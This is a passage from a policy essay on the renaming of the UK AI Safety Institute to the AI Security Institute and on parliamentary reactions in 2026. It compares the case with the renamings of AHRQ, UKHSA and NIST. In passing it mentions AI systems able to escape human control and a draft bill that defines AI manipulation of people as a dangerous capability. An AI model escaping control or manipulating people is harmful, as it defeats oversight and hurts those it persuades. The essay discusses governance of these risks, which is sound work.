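He was using the institute as evidence against the government and did not ask the committee to restore the institute's old remit. By then the Ada Lovelace Institute was putting effort into legislation. Its director, Gaia Marcus, spoke when the peer Chris Holmes launched his campaign for a general AI law. Holmes recalls in *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now* that she warned against a policy of "wait-and-see".

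This might count as a loss, since an organisation the founders had wanted as a partner was looking elsewhere for protection. But Ada would probably have wanted a law whatever the institute was called. The institute never had the power to compel companies, and people harmed by an unfair system need a body that has it.

### Whether other regulators could help

Defenders of the change reply to Birtwistle that others were already responsible for dealing with bias. Kyle pointed to his ministry's own programmes, but the argument is stronger when made about regulators. A laboratory experiment on chatbots does not directly help a woman rejected by a biased recruitment tool, who needs a court or an official who can investigate the employer.

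Britain has at least 13 regulators with remits relating to AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. One of them, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the privacy challenges of AI were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

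A former member of the Conservative government that founded the institute also defended this division of labour in the House of Lords on 4 June 2026. In the speech, republished on the website Parallel Parliament (2026), the peer wanted existing regulators to apply common principles, opposed a single AI regulator, and cited the AI Security Institute as something the country was doing well.

The recruitment example also shows where the argument is weak. Suppose the employer bought the tool from a supplier, who built it on a language model made by a third company. The applicant may never learn that software rejected her. If she finds out and complains, her legal claim will mostly be against the employer, who cannot see inside the model and did not design it. The Joint Committee reached much the same conclusion in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), finding that large developers were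 too free to pass legal liability on to the organisations using their systems, which were often less powerful and less able to spot the danger.

Birtwistle had told the committee that no regulator covered recruitment, employment, or large parts of the benefits and tax systems, and that very few rules applied to developing or selling AI. Existing regulators may also lack the means to act. In February 2026 the committee questioned the Information Commissioner's Office, the media regulator Ofcom, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which warned that new legal powers alone would not deal with the harms. The session also pointed to a need for more money and closer cooperation.

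The reply is therefore fairly convincing about complaints but weaker about prevention. British regulators lack the power to test an AI system before its release. The institute cannot demand access to models either, but developers let it test some early. When it dropped bias as a subject, Britain lost the public body best placed to find discrimination in a model before anyone used it. The loss was smaller than it sounds, because the institute had mostly stopped such work a year before the renaming.

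### What Parliament asked for in 2026

The Joint Committee published its report on 14 September 2026, after more than 70 written submissions and ten sessions of oral evidence. In *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, Rijo (2026) counted 59 findings, 20 of them formal recommendations. The committee wanted an AI bill that would put heavier duties on riskier systems and require advance approval for those that seriously threatened human rights. The bill would also ban some uses, such as software that infers people's emotions.

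It would also ban the development of systems powerful enough to cause widespread harm and escape human control. In 2023, campaigners against discrimination and researchers worried about losing control of AI often treated each other's subjects as a distraction. In this case, a human rights committee included both causes in one list of demands.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' complaint about the institute concerned its powers. Its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), points out that developers deal with the institute voluntarily and that it "has no statutory power". Both were true when it was called the AI Safety Institute. The release uses the new name without comment, and the summary of the committee's report credits the government with important steps to reduce some risks, "especially around national security".

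The demand for a new regulator predates the renaming. In July 2024 the government promised legislation on the most powerful models. The proposed regulator might look like a rival to the institute, since some of its work would overlap with what the institute does now. The lawyers Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) explain in *AI & Human Rights* that it would have authority to test new systems before they reached the market and to withdraw risky ones.

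The renaming may still have lost the institute a chance at a larger role. Legislators deciding which body should get new powers over AI would hesitate to choose one whose minister had publicly ruled out work on bias, since discrimination was one of the committee's main concerns. This is a guess about how the MPs and peers would reason, and the institute may not have wanted the role, since enforcement could have made developers less willing to share models.

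The committee that had listened to Birtwistle also wanted to put the institute on a statutory basis, which would have made it harder to abolish. The Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reported that the government would not commit to that, to a dedicated AI bill or to the new oversight body.

Others asked for the same protection. At an event in Parliament on 7 September, researchers and legislators called for licensing of advanced AI and a statutory footing for the institute (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*). In November a Commons committee with Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members described the institute's work as "invaluable". The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in the British rules on AI. One is the lack of legal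 powers to obtain models, since voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release. Another is the lack of any independent check on companies' safety claims. Khlaaf had asked for something close to such a check in 2025.

The summary of that report, which is subtitled "AI safety and security", treats the institute as one continuous body founded in 2023 and doesn't mention its change of name. By late 2026, MPs who wanted stricter control of AI seem to have regarded the Security Institute as something to build on, and they directed their criticism at ministers for leaving it without powers.

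Some critics kept objecting to the change itself, but the two cited here did not run anything the institute needed. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, published on the international law blog Opinio Juris in November 2025, described the British and American renamings as part of a "sharp turn" away from safety. In 2026, Tony Rost counted the narrower mandate against the institute's legitimacy.

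### Researchers and their money

Universities and AI safety researchers had more support to withdraw, because the institute depends on them for staff, ideas and scientific credibility. They could have refused its grants, but many accepted them after the renaming, under both the society and the alignment programmes. Researchers may take money from a body whose name they dislike, particularly in a field with few public funders, so accepting the grants shows tolerance more than approval. Chris Summerfield, who ran the institute's research on society and might have minded the renaming most, also stayed.

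Safety researchers also had less to complain about than campaigners did, because the institute kept working on loss of control. On the day of Kyle's speech, the Center for AI Policy acknowledged that "a name change alone can be just that", but it considered the possible narrowing of focus dangerous.

Some campaigners have also adopted the new word, "security". ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, called its proposed law the *UK ASI Security Bill*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. The draft gives "security" a wide meaning. One of the dangerous abilities it defines is manipulation, a system's ability to persuade people, on its own, to do things that would foreseeably cause serious harm, including psychological harm such as psychosis or prolonged isolation. The government's founding paper of 2023 had put manipulation under societal impacts.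 ControlAI also excluded opinions and conduct that the European Convention on Human Rights protects as free expression, which would answer part of the American complaint about censorship. The group may have chosen "security" because MPs respond to it, much as earlier advocates had replaced "existential" with "catastrophic".

The NIST consortium was the American centre's formal tie to universities and other outside bodies. In May 2026, NIST renamed it, added the promotion of American AI to its work and invited new members. An academic who had joined to find better ways of measuring bias could reasonably feel that it was no longer the same organisation. But NIST may have invited new members to expand the consortium or to replace those who had left. The membership lists from before and after would be better evidence, especially if they showed which universities and charities had stayed active.

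The administration ordered the centre to stop publishing evaluations, which will probably also hurt the centre's standing with researchers. But the administration would presumably have given the same order if the centre had kept "safety" in its title.

### Partner governments

Foreign governments share results with the British institute and test models jointly with it. They could have withdrawn that cooperation or chosen somebody else to lead their common work. The article in Opinio Juris accuses Britain of abandoning a long commitment to AI safety and aligning itself with Washington. Yet it also says that, nine months after Kyle dropped "safety" from the institute's name, the institute was leading or helping to lead many activities of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group formed in 2024 to share resources and evaluate models together.

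UK AISI went on to announce closer work with the Australian AI Safety Institute in May 2026 and a joint statement with Germany on "advanced AI safety and security" that June. The Australian institute has the name that the British one gave up, and British officials evidently did not insist on their new vocabulary abroad. 10 Downing Street also used the old term when it called the agreement that Andy Burnham wanted from the G20 a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

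Using the old word with foreign partners probably limited what the institute lost by changing its name. It also suggests that these governments cared less about what the institute called itself than about what it could do for them. Few countries have a public laboratory of comparable size, so a government that mildly disapproved of the British change would have had trouble finding a substitute and may have kept cooperating anyway.

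Britain's refusal to sign the Paris summit declaration may have done more diplomatic damage than the renaming, which happened the same week. The government said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal with harder questions of national security. Birtwistle treated the refusal and the renaming as parts of one retreat. In 2026 the Joint Committee advised the government to seek to join international declarations on AI safety. This seems to be a comment on Paris, although the committee's press release does not mention the summit.

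The clearest case of a partner government withholding something was the American hold on new models in September 2026. The British renaming is an unlikely cause, because the US government had removed "safety" from its own institute's name more than a year earlier.

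## What happened to other agencies and institutes

The British institute has had its current name for less than two years, which is too short a time to tell whether a new name protects an agency. Among agencies with longer records, the closest parallel is an American health research agency that nearly lost its funding in 1995, stopped its most disputed work in 1996 and got a new name in 1999.

### The agency with "policy" in its name

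Congress created the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR) in 1989 to study which medical treatments work. The physician John Wennberg had found that doctors in different parts of the United States treated similar patients very differently, and legislators hoped that better evidence would improve care and save money. *Are Appropriators Actually Authorizers in Sheep's Clothing?* (Ginieczki, 2010) traces the agency's dealings with Congress over 20 years. Ginieczki had been its congressional liaison for 14 years, so had seen many of the events but also had reason to think well of the agency. Ginieczki checked these recollections against interviews and hearing transcripts.

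Congressional staff originally put "policy" in the agency's title as a selling point, to show that the agency would do more than research. A lobbyist had complained that research on health services was as hard to sell as "a dead fish wrapped in newspaper". Ginieczki takes this story from a history of the agency, *AHCPR and the changing politics of health services research* (Gray, Gusmano and Collins, 2003), which notes that few people opposed the agency's creation.

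The agency was best known for its clinical practice guidelines, which recommended how doctors should treat particular conditions. It also analyzed data and estimated costs for President Clinton's plan to reform health care. The plan failed, and in January 1995 Republicans took control of the House of Representatives. They associated the agency with the plan, and the word "policy" in its name described what they disliked about it.

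The agency's guideline on lower back pain had meanwhile angered surgeons by finding no evidence to support spinal fusion, an operation that joins bones in the spine. Surgeons who favoured the operation lobbied members of the House subcommittee that set the agency's budget. One of these surgeons, Neil Kahanovitz, had a contact on the appropriations staff who was also a patient. Patients who had avoided a needless operation had no comparable lobby, and most would not have known that a guideline had helped them.

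Henry Bonilla, a Texas Republican on the subcommittee, told the agency's head that surgeons considered the study biased. He did not claim to know whether they were right, but said that when a perception becomes strong enough, "it may as well be real, whether it is or not".

Others besides surgeons also complained. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, and two other advisory bodies had questioned how effective the guidelines were. John Porter, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, thought the back pain guideline was credible but asked why a federal agency needed to produce guidelines at all, since medical societies wrote their own.

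### Giving up the guidelines

In 1995 the House Budget Committee accused the agency of "an advocacy role" in the health care debate and recommended ending its funding. In May a senator defended the agency in the Congressional Record (1995), arguing that its research was only beginning to produce benefits. That summer the House voted to cut its budget to $65 million. Porter and other senior members had already arranged for the House leadership to accept the Senate's higher figure in the final negotiations, so the vote was less dangerous to the agency than it looked.

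The agency received $125 million, about a fifth less than the year before, and had to cut its existing research grants and contracts by a quarter. Managed Care (1999), a trade magazine, reported that its budget had been "slashed in half", which is closer to the House vote than to the final figure.

In 1996 AHCPR's head, Clifton Gaus, told the subcommittee that the agency would stop writing guidelines. Congress had created the agency partly to write them, so this was a much larger concession than the British institute's decision to stop studying bias. The subcommittee praised Gaus's decision. Health services researchers lamented it more than any other change at the agency, although Ginieczki thinks it got the agency past a major political obstacle. Gaus was also reorganising the agency to respond faster to private companies. The agency said the aim was to give them scientific tools to control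 costs while improving quality.

John Eisenberg, a physician with good political connections, took over in 1997. At his first budget hearing, in March 1998, Porter asked how many people's lives the research was improving, and Eisenberg struggled to answer. He then made the "Porter Question" a test for the agency's plans and required researchers to explain how people would use their results. He and Ginieczki also visited members of the subcommittee, including Randall Cunningham, who had once tried to cut the agency's funding drastically. Cunningham offered to arrange a public meeting in San Diego where Eisenberg could explain the agency's work to constituents.

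Eisenberg said he felt it "critical that AHRQ be seen as a non-partisan agency", using the initials of the later name. He was thinking about what politicians believed, knew which politicians mattered, and changed the work as well as how he described it. The record of the AI institutes lacks this kind of evidence.

### Choosing the new name

The new name came from Congress. Bill Frist, a Republican senator, heart surgeon and friend of Eisenberg, worked with him on a law to renew the agency's expired authority. According to California Healthline's *AHCPR*, one of Frist's proposals would have created an "Agency for Healthcare Quality", dropping "research" as well as "policy". By September 1999 the Senate bill had "Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality" and the House bill "Agency for Health Research and Quality". President Clinton signed the law, which used the Senate's name, on 6 December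 1999.

Congress removed "policy" to make clear that the agency did not set rules for doctors, and added "quality" because it wanted the agency to lead federal research on quality. The law also ended the agency's duty to support guidelines and barred it from imposing national standards of medical practice. Because Frist and Eisenberg were friends, the renaming looks more like the work of Carpenter's bureau chiefs than anything in the record of the AI institutes does, although the published accounts don't show which of the two men proposed the new wording.

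Ginieczki thinks the law mostly confirmed what the agency was already doing. The budget record supports this, since funding had begun to return before the name changed.

| Fiscal year | Budget | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | $159.4 million | Set before Republicans controlled the House |
| 1996 | $125.2 million | Cut after the attack in the House |
| 1997 | $143.5 million | The agency had agreed to stop writing guidelines |
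| 1999 | $171.0 million | Last full year under the old name |
| 2000 | $203.8 million | Congress passed the new name |
| 2001 | $269.8 million | Included $50 million for reducing medical errors |
| 2009 | $372.1 million | Did not include separate economic stimulus money |

By 1999 the budget had risen 37% from its low point and passed its 1995 level, while the agency's name still included "policy". In announcing the new law, AHRQ described the next year's increase, of about 20%, as the largest in its history and a sign of bipartisan support. The new name may have made it easier for Republicans to vote for that increase. But the order of events suggests that dropping the guidelines and seeking the subcommittee's support did more to raise the budget.

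A report from the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, then helped the agency. Published on 29 November 1999, a week before Clinton signed the law, it estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and recommended that the agency get about $30 million to start studying the problem. Senator Arlen Specter held a hearing within days of the signing, during a congressional recess, and his subcommittee provided $50 million, about three-quarters of the agency's budget increase in 2001. The Institute had probably chosen the agency for its expertise rather than its new name, which was not yet law.

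### What the agency won and lost

In return for this support, the appropriations subcommittees expected a say in the agency's research. Ginieczki writes that the agency's autonomy diminished as its budget grew, because the subcommittees shaped its policies and it had learned that agreeing with them brought more money. The subcommittees also became protective of its programmes. So the agency recovered by becoming more useful to politicians, which Carpenter would not count as autonomy. The British AI institute, with more money and a prime minister who gives it assignments, may be following a similar path.

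The agency eventually returned to some of the research that had caused the trouble. A 2003 law authorised it to compare the effectiveness of different treatments, and the 2009 economic stimulus gave it $300 million to do so. Comparing treatments could offend surgeons just as the back pain guideline had, but the agency no longer issued its own guidelines telling doctors what to do with the results, having given them up as a concession in 1996.

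Opposition to the agency continued long after it dropped "policy" from its title. In August 2026, 27 years after that change, the campaign group Citizens' Council for Health Freedom thanked President Trump for cutting the agency's grants and said that he was doing "what Republicans should have finished in 1995". The group was still complaining about the old guidelines in *CCHF Thanks Trump for AHRQ Grant Cuts, Calls for Agency Shutdown* (2026).

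The agency shrank from 298 employees in fiscal 2024 to 103 in December 2025, the steepest fall among the health department's agencies, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Ranked*. Congress gave it $345 million for fiscal 2026, but by that summer it had spent less than $15 million of this on grants, according to CBS News' *Trump administration has quietly throttled an agency* (2026). AcademyHealth, the researchers' association that campaigned under an earlier name for better funding of this research in the 1980s, published its own count of the lost awards in *AHRQ Stopped Funding 150 Research Awards* (2026).

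The whole department was shrinking, which explains part of the loss. But the agency's standing in Congress, rebuilt over many years, did not protect it from an administration that declined to spend the money. The American AI centre's supporters are also in Congress, so it is vulnerable in the same way.

### From public health to health security

The British government put the word "security" in the name of a new health agency four years before Peter Kyle chose it for the AI institute. In August 2020, during the Covid pandemic, ministers announced that they would abolish Public Health England, the national agency for protecting and improving people's health. They planned to merge it with NHS Test and Trace, which ran testing and traced infected people's contacts, and the Joint Biosecurity Centre. *Public Health England is axed in favour of new health protection agency* (2020), a news report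 in the medical journal BMJ, gave the new agency's name as the National Institute for Health Protection.

Matt Hancock, the health secretary, made the decision, which the Institute for Government's *UK Health Security Agency* attributes to the perceived failings of Public Health England during the pandemic and to his wish for a body concerned only with health security. In March 2021 he changed the planned title to the UK Health Security Agency. The MJ, a local government magazine, described the earlier title as a working name. Hancock had settled the merger and the focus on infectious disease about seven months before he put "security" in the title, so he seems to have changed the purpose first and then chosen a name to match.

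Hancock also had to reassign the work that did not fit the new agency. The Health Foundation, a British charity, records that Public Health England's other public health functions went to a new Office for Health Promotion, later the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities. The health service took over Public Health England's regional and local support for screening and immunisation. The new agency announced on 1 October 2021 that it was fully operational.

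In the health reorganisation, health disparities became part of another organisation's title, so campaigners on the issue at least knew whom to contact. The AI institute's much smaller amount of work on bias had no such successor, which makes the Ada Lovelace Institute's complaints easier to understand.

The health case provides little evidence about whether the word "security" attracts money, because the government created the agency in a pandemic, when it would have paid for protection against disease under almost any title. The new name also did not save Public Health England, because it had already lost the confidence of the minister who could abolish it.

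### From Bureau of Standards to NIST

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent body of the American AI centre, has changed its name several times. According to NIST, it began as the National Bureau of Standards in 1901, lost the word "National" in 1903 and regained it in 1934. Congress turned it into NIST in 1988 through the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act, a response to foreign competition. Legislators wanted the laboratory to help companies turn inventions into products more quickly.

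The duties changed with the name. Congress wanted to make American industry more competitive while keeping the laboratory's traditional measurement work, and it added two programmes, including the Advanced Technology Program. *Responding to National Needs* (Schooley, 2000), the laboratory's official history for these years, describes the new name and charter as the end of a continual drift towards direct help for industry.

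Congress preserved the laboratory's legal identity. Under a note in the U.S. Code (1998), references to the National Bureau of Standards in other federal laws now mean NIST. Congress also kept "Standards" and added "Technology", so the laboratory could appeal to manufacturers without abandoning the scientists and engineers who relied on its measurements. In contrast, both AI institutes' name changes in 2025 removed the word that had appealed to earlier supporters.

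The 1988 law is also relevant to the dispute over Howard Lutnick's motives. Critics treat the AI centre's new emphasis on helping American companies as a break with its purpose. It probably was a break for the centre, but much less so for NIST, because Congress had made competitiveness part of NIST's mission 37 years earlier. However, Congress changed NIST's name by statute and provided new programmes, whereas Lutnick renamed the centre in a statement.

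### The AI institutes that kept "safety"

Japan, South Korea and Canada founded AI Safety Institutes in 2024, before either the British or the American institute dropped "safety" from its name. Australia founded its own after both name changes and still chose "safety", so its ministers evidently did not think the word would harm them.

This fits the reputational prediction that governments would keep "safety" where no powerful party objected to it. It also counts against the idea that advances in AI had made the word obsolete everywhere, since Australia faced the same technology. It does not help to distinguish reputation from political command as an explanation, because a minister who hears no complaints has no reason to order a change.

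The word "safety" has not prevented cooperation with Britain, whose institute has worked with both the Canadian and Australian institutes since changing its own name. The word's effect on access to American models is harder to judge. The American hold of September 2026 delayed the British institute despite its new name. An institute with "safety" in its title would probably have had to wait too, but there is no sign that it would have waited longer.

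Comparing budgets between countries would prove little, because governments differ in wealth and ambition, and only some of them hope to influence American developers. The American health agency is informative because its budget is on record before and after each change. No such comparison is possible for an institute that has kept its name. A better measure would be whether developers give unreleased models more readily to a renamed institute than to one of similar size and skill that kept "safety". Developers' agreements with the smaller institutes would help to answer that if they became public.

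### How far these cases can be trusted

The three older cases were chosen because they resemble the AI institutes, so they help show how a change of name can work but are poor evidence of how often it does. The health agency also survived, and people are more likely to study an agency that recovered than one that vanished. The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on science and was one of the bodies that had criticised the health agency's guidelines. Congress closed it in 1995 without giving it a chance to try a new name.

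Ginieczki is similarly cautious, arguing that a single case can refine a theory but that researchers may learn little from it even about the other congressional subcommittees that control agencies' budgets. The study of German, Dutch and French ministries has a much larger sample, but it explains when governments rename their units, not what the units gain.

A stronger test would compare the budgets and survival of every agency that a legislature had tried to abolish over some period, including those that kept their names and those that closed. Researchers would also have to record what each agency stopped doing, and when, because an agency under attack often changes its work and its name together.
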